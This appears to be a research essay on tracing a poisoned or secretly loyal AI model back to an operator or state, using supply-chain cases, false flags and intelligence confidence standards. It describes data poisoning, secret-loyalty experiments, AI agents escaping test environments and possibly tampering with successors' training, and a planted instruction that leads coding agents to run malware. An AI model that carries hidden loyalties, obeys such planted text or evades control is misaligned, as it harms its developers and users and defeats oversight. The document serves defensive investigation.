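A more patient operator can join a public project and earn the right to change it. XZ Utils is a compression program that comes with almost every Linux system. In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending the project small, useful fixes. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) describes what happened next. The project's maintainer, Lasse Collin, came under sustained pressure, and Jia Tan became a co-maintainer. Jia Tan first built a release in March 2023 and added a backdoor, hidden in test files, in early 2024. An engineer discovered it in March 2024 after noticing a half-second delay.

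Jia Tan put a backdoor in ordinary software, but the same approach could work on a public dataset that depends on volunteers. Checking a volunteer's past work might not help much. According to *Wolves in the Repository* (2025), only eight of Jia Tan's commits contained malicious code, and most of the others looked like normal development.

The Jia Tan account was publicly active for more than two years, but investigators still couldn't agree on which continent it was operated from. Each commit records the time zone set on its author's computer. Colomar (2024), in *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, counted 676 commits with the time zone of China and its neighbours. Another 14 had a zone two or three hours ahead of UTC and followed a seasonal clock change that Moscow doesn't observe. Colomar suspected Israel, but Finland, Greece and Ukraine also keep those hours. Colomar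 also found two commits made less than 90 minutes apart whose time zones differed by five hours. Nobody could have travelled that far in that time, so either at least two people used the account or someone had changed the setting.

Bachmeyer (2024), in *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, replied that a time zone is trivial to fake and that an operator might choose Israel's because everyone would suspect Israel. Working hours are harder to fake, though Bachmeyer considered even these a weak indicator. About 85% of the commits fell within the five hours after noon UTC, which is 8 p.m. to 1 a.m. in China and 9 a.m. to 2 p.m. in eastern Brazil. Bachmeyer thought the latter region an unlikely base. Jia Tan also often worked on Friday nights and mostly took Sundays off, which doesn't suggest an observant Jewish office.

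The accounts that pressured Collin might have led investigators to the operator behind Jia Tan. An expert quoted by The Intercept (2024) thought the accounts fitted the usual pattern of fake accounts run by one party, but couldn't rule out coincidence. Login records at the email provider and code platform might show whether those accounts shared an IP address with Jia Tan's. The records might also be no help, since Jia Tan connected to at least one chat network through a VPN in Singapore, which hid the user's real address.

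King reports in *Chinese Government official's son gloats about multi-year hack targeting Australian intelligence agencies* that a Chinese citizen claimed responsibility for the attack while boasting in a private chat with hackers who worked for the Chinese government. He said that one colleague had run the account and another had written the backdoor. But he wrote this 48 hours after the discovery became public, so he could have taken the technical details from the news. Australia's cyber intelligence agency commented on the attack but did not name a culprit.

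The man could have offered much better proof by signing a message with the backdoor's secret key. The backdoor obeys only commands signed with that key, as Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2024) explains. btw.media notes that Jia Tan's public record doesn't establish a real identity, location, employer or motive. No government has publicly named a sponsor.

### Data vendors and upstream models

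A labelling firm has to pay its workers, so it usually knows more about them than a code platform knows about its users. If all the poisoned examples came from one worker's account, the payments may lead to a bank account and a name. The name could still be wrong, because workers sometimes share or sell their accounts. If the examples came from many workers on the same project, investigators should look at the project's instructions and at anyone who could edit the answers afterwards.

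They should also compare the vendor's copy of the dataset, if the vendor kept one, with the developer's. If the poisoned examples appear only in the developer's copy, somebody probably added them after delivery, and the vendor's staff are no longer the obvious suspects. Banerjee and Aarne want more research into how vendors could prove the integrity of what they sell, for example with custody records that a customer can audit.

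Investigators can make a similar comparison for an upstream model. If the hash of the weights the developer downloaded matches the hash the publisher recorded at release, the compromise probably happened before publication. The hosting site may have a record of which account uploaded the model and from what address. But a foreign publisher may refuse to share its training records even if it has done nothing wrong.

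### Stolen accounts and valid signatures

An intruder can take over an account that already has permission to make changes. In June 2026 a self-spreading program called Miasma took over such an account at Red Hat, a large supplier of Linux software. Microsoft (2026) counted 32 malicious packages, across more than 90 versions, on npm, a public registry of JavaScript code. The packages carried authentic provenance signatures, which record the source code a package came from and the automated system that built it. The signatures were accurate because Red Hat's own system built the packages after the intruder added malicious code.

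A signed model could mislead investigators. If someone poisons the training data before the developer's system trains and signs the model, the signature will still be valid. It will help rule out a later swap of the weights, but it won't show that the people who supplied the data were honest.

Investigators should also verify signatures themselves. Microsoft reports that Miasma republished packages with forged provenance, and the SANS Internet Storm Center warns of fake provenance statements that a registry's web pages display as real.

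Investigators may struggle even to establish how an attacker took over an account. Tenable reported that a Red Hat employee's credential had been in the logs of password-stealing malware for seven weeks before the attack. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) instead attributes the compromise to a malicious extension for a code editor. Investigators should look for whoever bought the credential if Tenable is right, or whoever published the extension if Red Hat is. Red Hat's finding probably deserves more weight, since the company could examine its own machines.

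Four days after the first malicious packages appeared, Miasma reached one of Microsoft's code repositories. Kurmi (2026), in *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again*, found that the malicious commit had the name of a contributor whose account an intruder had used 17 days earlier, and a date in March 2020. Kurmi gives three possible explanations: the contributor had never replaced all the stolen credentials, the worm had stolen new ones, or the intruder used somebody else's account and typed in this contributor's name. In the third case, investigators who seized the contributor's laptop would be examining the wrong machine.

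A commit's author can set its date to anything, so records made by third parties are more reliable. In the earlier attack through the same account, someone registered a domain for the control server on 16 May and obtained a security certificate for it 14 minutes later, three days before the malicious packages appeared. The intruder couldn't have backdated either record without help from the registrar or the certificate authority.

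Evidence of this kind can disappear from public view quickly. Hours after the malicious commit, GitHub, which hosts the code, disabled 73 Microsoft repositories in 105 seconds. This protected users, but outsiders who hadn't already copied the files had to rely on GitHub or Microsoft for them.

### Who was behind Miasma

NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* is too confident in attributing Miasma to TeamPCP, a criminal group that had spent months planting malicious code in open-source software. Datadog Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud Goes Open Source* (2026) reports that what appeared to be the complete source code of TeamPCP's earlier worm turned up on GitHub on 12 May, with instructions to change the keys and server addresses as needed. Krebs's *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (2026) reports that the group then offered $1,000 to whoever could carry out the largest attack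 with the code. By June, therefore, many people could have built something like Miasma. Dataminr considers the attribution uncertain, and Tenable lists Miasma's operator separately from TeamPCP.

Kurmi found that the May attack on Microsoft's software used a server already associated with TeamPCP. This is evidence of a link, but the attack came a week after the code's release, and a copycat might have left an old server address in place. Miasma also shuts down on computers with certain regional settings. Criminals often write malware this way to avoid infecting computers in their own country, so the settings could suggest the original author's nationality, but a copycat would inherit the check with the rest of the code.

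The security firm OX Security suggested that TeamPCP released its code partly to obscure who was responsible for its attacks, as quoted in Security Boulevard's *TeamPCP Takes Cover by Releasing Source Code on GitHub, Spurs Copycats* (2026). A state could do the same by publishing a set of poisoned training examples and waiting for others to use them.

Investigators had more success with the group itself. In August 2026 Australian police charged two alleged members, men aged 21 and 23 from Western Australia. Flare's *Unmasking TeamPCP* (2026) recounts how the security firm identified one man. Otto's *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged* (2026) reports that Flare started with an alias on GitHub. The alias led to an account in the man's real name on a service that pays people for reporting security flaws, and to a profile listing the address of a server that had controlled one of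 the group's worms. A password tied to a school email address then led to more of his accounts, including a gaming page with a picture of a cat that also appeared on a TeamPCP Telegram account.

None of this required secret intelligence, but it depended on the group having been careless for years. *TeamPCP Traced Back to 2020 Cryptojacking Operation* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Oligo traced the group's infrastructure back to 2020. An intelligence officer who created one identity to poison one dataset would leave much less evidence.

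The charges are unproven, and the group's structure is disputed. Flare concluded with high confidence that this man ran TeamPCP, while a Google analyst told Krebs that it was a community with no single operator. *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (Martin, 2026) reports that police seized the suspects' devices and allege that both men received cryptocurrency for their roles. Those devices and payments might reveal who else was involved.

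The person who steals a credential may not be the one who uses it. In March 2026 TeamPCP compromised LiteLLM, software that connects users to many AI models, and collected keys and other secrets from more than 2,500 organisations, according to an analysis that Krebs cites. The group also said it would buy useful access from entrants in its contest. Tenable describes a market in which some criminals collect credentials, others sell them, and others, including a group linked to North Korea, use them. Evidence that TeamPCP stole an engineer's password would therefore not show who used it to edit a dataset.

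Banerjee and Aarne don't count criminals among the most likely culprits, because corrupting a model pays badly compared with ransomware or theft. But a criminal can make money by selling access to someone with another reason to corrupt the model.

### Whom an insider works for

When an access log names an employee, investigators should first check that the employee was there by comparing the login with door records, the device used and the employee's whereabouts that day. If these agree, the employee probably made the change, but investigators still need to learn why.

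The employee may be working for a foreign intelligence service. Unexplained income, travel or contact with foreign officials would support this, and banks, phone companies and border agencies hold most of the evidence. An employer can't compel them to hand it over, so the police or a security service must take over the investigation. The employee might not know who the sponsor is. A recruiter could pose as a consultant for a rival company, so an employee who confesses honestly might still name the wrong sponsor.

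The employee may also have acted on orders from inside the company. Banerjee and Aarne are especially worried about executives, who can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review that follows. An executive could get the data added without touching it, by telling an engineer that 300 strange examples were for a confidential customer. The log would then show the name of an engineer who believed the work was legitimate. Investigators should ask who requested the change and who exempted it from the usual checks. Someone outside the company needs to lead the inquiry, because a suspect with enough authority could otherwise choose the investigators and decide what they see.

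An employee with a grievance or a political cause may act without a sponsor. Angry messages or earlier sabotage would suggest this, but failing to find a foreign contact is only weak evidence that there was none, since a competent intelligence service would try to hide one. A grievance also makes someone easier to recruit, so investigators who find an obvious personal motive should keep looking for payments and contacts.

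### AI agents as suspects

The culprit may be an AI agent rather than a person. Banerjee and Aarne list AI agents among the possible attackers because an agent with goals its developer never intended might tamper with its successor's training to pass those goals on. They thought the models of the time probably weren't capable of this. By late 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems, according to Reuters' account of a Bloomberg report in December. Those incidents don't show that an agent can plant a lasting behaviour in another model, but developers already use agents to write code, and some of that work could give an agent access to training data.

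If an AI agent planted the data or made the change on its own initiative, there would be no sponsor to accuse. Investigators should rule out an agent before attributing activity on an employee's account to that employee. The developer may have a record of every instruction the agent received and every command it ran, which is more than investigators normally get from a human suspect. But the developer may prefer to blame a foreign government than admit that it lost control of its own system.

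Investigators could also blame an AI agent for something a person made it do. In the attack on Microsoft's repository, Kurmi found files that could make several coding tools run a malicious program as soon as a developer opened the folder. One file was a plain-English instruction telling an AI agent that running the program was part of setting up the project. The log on a victim's computer might show only that the agent had started the program. To identify the person responsible, investigators would have to find out who wrote the instruction.

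### Tamper-evident logs and two-person approval

Many of these inquiries would be easier if the culprit couldn't edit the records. In a tamper-evident log, each entry contains a hash of the entry before it. Changing an old entry breaks the chain unless the culprit also rewrites every later entry, and an outside party that keeps copies of recent hashes will notice if that happens. Banerjee and Aarne recommend storing training data on systems that allow additions but not changes, and logging every filter and edit developers apply. They also want developers to record which model generated each artificial training example, which would help investigators who suspect an agent.

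A log like this could prove that a certain account added 300 examples on a certain day, but not who was using the account. Like routine hashing, logging helps only if it begins before the compromise.

Under two-person approval, a change takes effect only after a second person accepts it. Banerjee and Aarne propose it for dataset changes and new model releases. An operator would then need an accomplice, a second stolen account or a change that looks innocent to the reviewer. An accomplice might confess, and stealing a second account leaves more traces.

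The software has to enforce the rule, however. According to Help Net Security's *Red Hat npm packages compromised in new Mini Shai-Hulud malware wave*, the security firm Wiz found that the intruder at Red Hat had bypassed code review. The reviewer also has to be independent and able to understand the change. Jia Tan spent more than a year earning the XZ project's trust to approve other people's work, then hid the backdoor in binary files that a person can't simply read. If executives can waive the rule, a developer could reduce the risk by sending a record of every waiver to someone the executives can't dismiss.

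Banerjee and Aarne admit that many such measures slow researchers down, which discourages companies from adopting them. A developer could start with the fine-tuning data and the final weights, which relatively few people need to change. Two people can't read and approve trillions of tokens from the web, and the developer couldn't use its internal logs to identify a stranger who wrote a poisoned page. But if the developer recorded the page's address and the time of download, investigators would know which registrar or hosting company to ask, and which dates to ask about.

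## Linking the operator to a government

Investigators may have traced the compromise to a named employee who added 300 strange examples to a dataset, or only to a cluster of accounts that uploaded poisoned files. In either case, the operator could be working for a government. To find out, investigators have to connect the operator to a government's tools, people, money or orders. Most of the evidence for that lies outside the model and the developer's records.

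### Overlap with earlier operations

Investigators usually start by checking whether they have seen the operator before, because attackers reuse software and servers across operations. Davis and colleagues describe how such reuse helped to explain the theft of $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016. The malware contained a file-wiping function also found in malware from other attacks, including the one on Sony Pictures in 2014. Researchers attribute both the theft and the Sony attack to a group they call Lazarus. The thieves also misspelled "foundation" as "fandation", and the same typo in another attack would have been further evidence of a link.

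Shared code is better evidence if outsiders couldn't have obtained it. Rid and Buchanan give the example of Duqu, a spying program that shared key parts with Stuxnet. The security firm Symantec concluded that Duqu's makers had Stuxnet's source code, which nobody could get just by capturing a copy of the finished worm. But FireEye has found suppliers that provide the same software to several hacking groups, so a match may identify only the supplier.

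Even a good match usually identifies a group, not a government. Symantec tied the bank theft to Lazarus, while other, less formal reports tied Lazarus to North Korea. The conclusion that North Korea was responsible depends on both links. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2025) notes that security firms have generally stopped at the first link and left governments to make the second. Firms also define these groups differently. FireEye's APT28 is roughly, but perhaps not exactly, CrowdStrike's Fancy Bear, so evidence that matches one may not match the other.

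Davis and colleagues argue that investigators need to follow attackers across many incidents, potentially over years, but nobody has published a collection of poisoned datasets from known state operations to compare a new one with. Investigators are more likely to find a link to earlier operations in the ordinary hacking around the compromise, such as the malware that stole an engineer's password or the server that hosted the poisoned pages. An intelligence service may have used the same server in other operations even if it has never tampered with a model before.

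### Working hours, language and personal slips

In 2014 the US government charged five Chinese army officers with hacking. Their malware's control servers were active on weekdays during Shanghai office hours, with a lull at lunchtime. Rid and Buchanan observe that such patterns are easy to fake, yet investigators often use them to support a theory they already have. As with Jia Tan, the hours suggest a region at best. They don't show that the operator works for a government, because private citizens there keep the same hours.

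Language is probably weaker evidence of an operator's origin now than it was in 2014. That year Kaspersky, a Russian security firm, suspected that Spanish speakers had written a spying program called Careto, partly because it contained slang that a foreigner would be unlikely to use. Faking that slang then took a fluent speaker, but an operator can now ask a language model for poisoned text in idiomatic Spanish, including a native speaker's typical mistakes.

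Personal slips can reveal much more. A CrowdStrike researcher looking into the alias "cpyy" found registration records in the name of Chen Ping, and then an online photo album with a folder called "office". The pictures showed military hats and a building in Shanghai, which he identified as the headquarters of a Chinese army unit. Rid and Buchanan find this convincing, though they report that FireEye and Kaspersky were more sceptical of research into online identities. A rival state seems unlikely to have built up somebody's photo album to frame that unit. But this kind of evidence exists only if the operator was careless, and they may not have been.

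### Intercepts, informants and money

An intercepted phone call or an informant in the responsible agency may reveal who gave an order. In 1998 American investigators discovered that foreign spies had been taking files from the Defense Department, NASA and several universities, a case they named Moonlight Maze. The FBI was initially overwhelmed. When the Defense Department joined the investigation, its intelligence staff started from the forensic data and added intercepts and human sources. They also checked old overhead photographs of suspect buildings for recently installed communications equipment. According to Rid and Buchanan, who interviewed former members of the team, this wider evidence allowed the team to attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

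The same approach could work for a model. An informant might know that a foreign service had been asking how a developer filters its training data. An agency that already eavesdrops on that service could note how its officers react when the developer suddenly withdraws the model. But informants can lie or repeat office gossip, and an officer who sounds surprised may not have been told about the operation.

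The United States shares intelligence with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, while most other countries have access to far less. Private firms usually lack intercepts, but Davis and colleagues think a global company may see more than a weak intelligence service does. Some antivirus companies collect data about their customers' files and networks even when nothing is wrong, and phone companies and social networks hold account records that a government may have to request or demand. If the operator used a commercial AI model to write the poisoned text, the model's provider may still have the prompts and billing details.

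Payments can expose a sponsor who did none of the technical work. But a payment doesn't show what the money was for, and an intelligence service will probably pay through a front company.

A financial motive doesn't rule out a state. Many people assumed that ordinary criminals had robbed Bangladesh's central bank, until American officials suggested a year later that North Korea was involved. Alexander Leslie, in *The Journal of Intelligence, Conflict, and Warfare*, also describes states using criminals' malware and hijacked computers to make their own activity look like everyday crime. A poisoned dataset that arrives through a criminal's server could therefore have come from a criminal or a state.

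### Two false flags

On 8 April 2015, hackers posing as Islamic State drew attention to their attack on the broadcaster TV5Monde by replacing its profile pictures with a black screen reading "CYBERCALIPHATE" and "Je suIS IS", a play on "Je suis Charlie", the slogan that followed that year's terrorist attacks in France.

France's cybersecurity agency and FireEye examined evidence that the hackers had not displayed publicly. By June, FireEye had used servers, malware and timestamps to link the attack to APT28, which researchers associate with Russian military intelligence. The timestamps would have been easy to fake, but the servers were better evidence because the Cyber Caliphate's website shared a block of network addresses with machines that APT28 was already known to use. The investigators made this link without identifying a clear motive, and two years later Davis and colleagues still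 called the attack's objectives "obscure".

The false flag at the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, was meant to fool experts. On 9 February, around the start of the opening ceremony, malware that analysts named Olympic Destroyer disrupted the Games' website and the stadium's Wi-Fi. Analysts soon found resemblances to North Korean, Chinese and Russian code. The most precise match was in the Rich header, where Microsoft's programming tools record which tools built a program. Part of Olympic Destroyer had exactly the same Rich header as a data-wiping program from Lazarus.

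Kaspersky then showed that the header could not be genuine. The header listed a version of Microsoft's tools from 1998, but the program referred to a Windows component that did not exist until later. Somebody had copied the header from the North Korean program. North Korea also had little reason to disrupt the ceremony, since it had sent athletes and its leader's sister. Russia had a grievance because Olympic officials had barred it from competing under its own flag over doping.

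The discovery that the header was forged undermined the main evidence against North Korea, but it didn't identify the forger. Michael Matonis, a researcher at FireEye, started from a malicious document connected with the attack and followed shared tools and servers to a web domain that hackers had used against American state election boards in 2016. In October 2020 the United States charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks, and Britain said that their agency had posed as North Korean and Chinese hackers.

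In the TV5Monde attack, the apparent motive was misleading, and technical traces corrected the error. In the Pyeongchang attack, motive suggested the right culprit, while the most exact technical match was forged. Neither kind of evidence should therefore be ranked above the other in general. In both cases, things the attackers needed for the operation, mainly their servers, exposed them, and the misleading clues were ones they had added only to deceive.

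### When the model favours State A

Suppose further tests show that the coding model writes flawed programs for the US government and also steers American agencies towards software from one country, State A. The obvious conclusion is that A is responsible.

Blagden (2020), in *Deterring Cyber Coercion*, argues that an attacker can hide its identity completely but can only obscure its interests, since an attack that advanced none of them would be pointless. Iran didn't need advanced forensics to suspect that Stuxnet came from Israel, the United States or one of their allies. Blagden even thinks a victim can deter attacks without knowing which suspect is guilty, by threatening an interest that all the suspects share.

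Joe Kwon argues in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* that a model would plausibly be made loyal to only a limited number of actors, and that investigators can narrow the list by asking who could carry out the attack. If State A would gain from the loyalty and has a capable intelligence service, it meets two criteria that most suspects don't meet.

Whoever instils a loyalty also chooses its beneficiary. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, made models that favoured one politician and almost never acted for similar figures. Kwon describes another experiment, by Draganov and colleagues, that made GPT-4.1 favourable towards the United Kingdom. Neither result is evidence against the politician or the British government. A state that wanted to frame A could likewise choose A as the beneficiary, without needing anything from A.

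This doesn't refute Blagden, because a framer has interests too, though different ones. He gives the example of Russia attacking American forces in Asia in a way that seems to help China, so that the United States and China weaken each other. Investigators of a loyal model should therefore ask separately who gains while the loyalty stays hidden and who gains once somebody finds it. State A gains while it stays hidden, but a state that wants a quarrel between A and the United States gains from its discovery.

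How well the operator hid the loyalty may help show whether A was behind it or was framed. If the loyalty went unnoticed for nine months and won contracts for A's companies, a framer would have spent that time helping the country it wanted to hurt. That's possible, but it is a lot of help to give a country just to frame it. If the model reveals its loyalty in the first week of testing, A got almost nothing from it. Investigators should also find out how the loyalty was discovered. An anonymous tip that identifies both the trigger and the beneficiary deserves a lot of suspicion.

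Other states may share A's interests. Blagden imagines a case in which Saudi Arabia made Stuxnet and was content to watch Iran punish Israel for it. Likewise, flaws in US government software are useful to any intelligence service that knows about them.

The loyalty may also have arisen by accident. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* argues that a loyalty is less incriminating when its beneficiary is prominent in the training data, because the model is then more likely to have picked it up by accident. General warmth towards a large country is therefore weak evidence. A preference for one obscure procurement office in that country would be much harder to explain as an accident, although a rival intelligence service might also know of the office and could have planted the preference to implicate A.

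Blagden suggests that a framed state could clear itself by giving up whatever the attack gained for it, since a guilty state would be reluctant to give up a real benefit. I doubt this would work well for a secret loyalty. Once the developer has withdrawn the model, the loyalty is useless, so a guilty state loses nothing by renouncing it. Cancelling the contracts its companies had won would be some sacrifice, but the state can't give back the secrets it has read.

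A better clue may be how A communicated with the model, if it did. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* notes that a model which takes instructions from its beneficiary needs a way to recognise it, such as a password or a fact only the beneficiary would know. The password's existence proves little, because a framer can invent one. But if the developer's logs show that someone used it repeatedly before the discovery, investigators can try to trace the account and connection used. If an informant then finds the same password in A's own files, a framer would have had to get into those files to plant it.

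### What each clue would cost to fake

Nobody has measured these costs, so the order below is a rough judgement.

| Clue pointing to State A | What a rival would need to fake it | Cost | Who can usually collect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model favours A | A decision to name A as beneficiary | Very low | Anyone who can test the model |
| Language, time zone, working hours | Different settings, a language model, some late nights | Low | Code platforms, developers, security firms |
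| Code resembling A's earlier malware | A captured copy, or the source code for a deeper match | Low to high | Security firms, intelligence agencies |
| Servers that A's operators used before | Control of them, or space rented alongside them | Moderate | Hosting companies, security firms |
| Payments from A | Real money and a believable payer in A | Moderate to high | Banks, police |
| Months of hidden, useful service to A | Willingness to help A in the meantime | High | The developer and its customers |
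| Private conversations among A's officials | Control of people or channels inside A's government | Very high | A few intelligence agencies |

These costs are for an operator who picked A before starting. They are higher for one who tries to redirect the blame afterwards, when other people already have the weights.

The last row is also the one where A itself has the advantage. If A suspects that the Americans are listening, its officers can easily stage a conversation in which they pretend to be baffled by the model. It is therefore easier for A to fake intercepts that clear it than for someone else to fake intercepts that implicate it.

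Some clues are easy to fake, and a determined state could fake several at once. If the beneficiary, the working hours and the language all point to state A, they may not be three independent pieces of evidence, because another state could have planned all three together with little effort. A single payment that investigators can trace to A's defence ministry would be stronger evidence.

### Testing the rival explanations

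Investigators who begin with a suspect tend to find evidence against that suspect. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi officials discovering that a few local Shia activists had attacked the state oil company. Officials who distrusted Shia citizens might assume Iran had given the orders, even if nothing connected the activists to Tehran. An American team that finds a model favouring China or Russia would be similarly tempted to blame that country's government.

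Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, developed analysis of competing hypotheses to counter this habit. Its main steps are:

1. List every explanation worth considering, including unwelcome ones.
2. List the evidence, and anything that ought to be there but isn't.
3. Ask how well each item fits each explanation, working through one item at a time.
4. Set aside items that fit every explanation equally well, because they can't help to choose between them.
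5. Prefer the explanation with the least evidence against it, even if another has more in its favour.
6. Check which few items the conclusion rests on, and whether any of them could be mistaken or forged.

Model behaviour that seems to implicate State A has at least five possible explanations. State A may have compromised the model, or another state may have done so while imitating A. A private actor may be responsible, such as a criminal, a terrorist group or an investor who wants A's companies to do well. An insider may have acted without a sponsor. The behaviour may also be an accident of training.

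Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders and terrorist groups as moderately likely to try such an attack. They think the risk of attribution deters states. If so, a state that goes ahead anyway has a good reason to make the evidence point to someone else.

Here is how some invented findings about the coding model might fit:

| Finding | State A | A state imitating A | Private actor | Insider acting alone | Accident |
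|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model favours A | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits if A is prominent in the data |
| All 300 examples teach the same exploitable flaw | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits poorly |
| The engineer who added them had received money from a front company | Fits | Fits | Possible | Fits poorly | Fits poorly |
| State B's intelligence service has used that company before | Fits poorly | Fits, if B is the imitator | Fits poorly | Fits poorly | Fits poorly |
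| Intercepts suggest that A's officers are baffled by the discovery | Fits poorly | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |

The first row barely helps distinguish between the explanations, although it seemed to settle the case. The fourth row helps the most, so it is the one to check most carefully. A might have hired the company because it would lead investigators to B.

The second column shows a weakness in the method. No evidence counts against "A state imitating A", and none could, because the explanation fits both evidence for A and evidence against A. The lack of contrary evidence is therefore no reason to favor it. Investigators should replace it with a specific hypothesis that could turn out to be false, for example that State B paid the engineer in March and tipped off the auditors in December. This would require B to have known the trigger by December and somebody in B to have sent the tip.

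The columns can also overlap, since an insider may be working for State A and a criminal may be selling to State B. A team that treats "insider" and "State A" as competing explanations could find a guilty employee and reject State A, even if the employee was working for it. It is safer to list the combinations as separate explanations.

Experimental support for the method is modest. In 2019 Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel tested it with 50 intelligence analysts and found only mixed evidence that the method reduced the tendency to favour a first guess. The table can also look more objective than it is, because someone has to decide what "fits poorly" means. It also doesn't give the probability of any explanation. Rid and Buchanan suggest that when the stakes are high enough, a separate team should repeat the analysis or check the first team's work. It would help if that team filled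 in its own table before seeing the first one.

The table is probably most useful for deciding what to look for next. If only A and B remain, more tests of the model won't distinguish them, because both would have built the same thing. The investigators should find out whether anyone used the flaws to enter American systems before the discovery, and where the stolen files went.

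## Weighing the evidence and stating confidence

Heuer's method doesn't show how probable each explanation is, which a president deciding whether to accuse State A will want to know. Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires US intelligence agencies to use a standard vocabulary for stating probabilities. The directive comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies.

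### The seven probability terms

Analysts who want to express a probability in words must use one of two sets of terms:

| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
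| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

The scale stops at 99%, so analysts have no term for certainty, but officials sometimes claim it in public. Rob Joyce, then the NSA's cybersecurity director, said that when the White House names a culprit, as it did after the Sony Pictures attack, "that's 100 percent" confidence, according to SC Magazine's *Nation-state actors not keen on false flag cyberattacks*.

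The word "likely" can also appear in documents that don't follow the scale. In their September 2026 advisory on distillation, three US agencies wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it. One of them, CISA, isn't an intelligence agency, and the directive doesn't cover purely law-enforcement information, so a reader can't be sure that "likely" meant 55% to 80%.

A probability can describe what analysts know about a past event, just as a doctor can say that a patient probably had a virus last week. Garzoni (2024), in *How to Identify a Cyber Adversary*, mentions a debate about whether terms like "probably" suit attribution, since the act has already happened and somebody definitely did it.

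### Why "very likely" and "high confidence" are different claims

"Very likely" describes the chance that State A compromised the model, while "high confidence" describes how good the basis for that estimate is. Under the directive, confidence can depend on the analysts' reasoning, the quantity and quality of their sources, and how well they understand the subject.

Suppose two teams both put the chance that State A did it at 85%, which each would report as "very likely". The first team has intercepts, bank records and two informants who don't know each other, while the second has one informant and the model's behaviour. If an informant turns out to be lying, the first team's estimate might fall to 80% and the second's to 40%, so only the first team has grounds for high confidence.

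Investigators can also be highly confident in a middling probability. If they had established beyond serious dispute that the operator worked for either A or B, but had found nothing to favour one over the other, they could be highly confident that the chance of A was about even.

ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. In a 2019 paper, released in 2024, researchers at the National Intelligence University give an example with two imaginary countries. An analyst could sensibly write that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow, then state moderate confidence in that judgement in a second sentence. They call it nonsensical to write that Sylvania will almost certainly invade and that confidence is low. Evidence weak enough to warrant low confidence usually doesn't justify near certainty.

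Analysts often state a probability or a level of confidence, but not both. Saylor Academy's *Looking at the Fine Print* cites a US estimate in which analysts judged "with high confidence" that Iran would not be able to produce enough plutonium for a weapon before about 2015. They gave no probability, so the judgment reads as a certainty.

The US assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election, reproduced in OODA Loop's *Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections*, has the same gap. The CIA, FBI and NSA all agreed that Russia's government had wanted to help Donald Trump's chances. The CIA and FBI had high confidence in this and the NSA had moderate confidence, but none of them stated how probable it was.

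*Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, a study by the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, found that governments stated a level of confidence or likelihood in only a few of their public accusations.

Even a stated confidence level may be hard to interpret. The National Intelligence University researchers found that most agencies used the same three levels but disagreed about the criteria. All of them put most weight on the quality of the sources. Some also considered how many assumptions the analysts had made, how hard the question was, or whether someone might be deceiving them. Analysts also seemed to choose "moderate" by default for most products. If so, readers learn very little from the word.

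### The 2018 guide to cyber attribution

In 2018 ODNI published *A Guide to Cyber Attribution*, which defines the three levels for this particular kind of judgement. ODNI's *Cyber Threat Framework* describes the guide as a set of best practices and a simple scheme for describing attribution when information is incomplete or contradictory. According to the Congressional Research Service, the levels are:

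- **High:** the investigators believe beyond a reasonable doubt that the accused party is responsible, and see no viable alternative.
- **Moderate:** the evidence is clear and convincing, but alternatives are possible.
- **Low:** the evidence points to a particular party, but there are significant gaps.

These definitions partly undo the separation the directive is meant to enforce. An analyst who sees no viable alternative to State A must also think A is almost certainly responsible. "High confidence" in a cyber attribution may therefore include a claim about probability, while in an estimate about plutonium it may describe only the sources. *Confidence assessment*, by the security firm Sophos, gives a third definition that ties high confidence to several good sources, few assumptions and a low potential for deception, and warns that such judgements might still be wrong.

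The guide's indicators are the attacker's tradecraft (habitual methods), the malware, the infrastructure, the attacker's intent, and information from outside sources such as security firms and the press. Most of these are hard to apply to a compromised model, because a backdoor carries few of the traces that malware does and the party it appears to benefit may be a decoy.

Tradecraft is normally among the better indicators. The second part of Garzoni's article on the news site Dark Reading explains that attackers replace their tools and servers but find it harder to change how they work. Investigators, however, have no public collection of earlier cases to compare those habits against, so infrastructure is the indicator that carries over best.

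### An invented case

The following case about the coding model is invented, including its numbers. The investigators are considering four explanations: State A, State B posing as State A, an insider acting privately, and an accident of training.

Analysts first give each explanation a prior probability, which is how probable it seems before they consider the clues. Then, for each clue and each explanation, they estimate a likelihood, which is the probability of finding that clue if that explanation is true.

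| Explanation | Prior | Specific, reproducible trigger | Behaviour favours A | Overlap with A's earlier infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| State B posing as A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Private insider | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Accident | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.02 |

The priors add up to 1 because the investigators assume that exactly one explanation is true. The likelihoods in a column don't have to add up to 1, since several explanations can predict the same clue.

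Bayes' theorem combines the two kinds of number:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) ÷ P(E)

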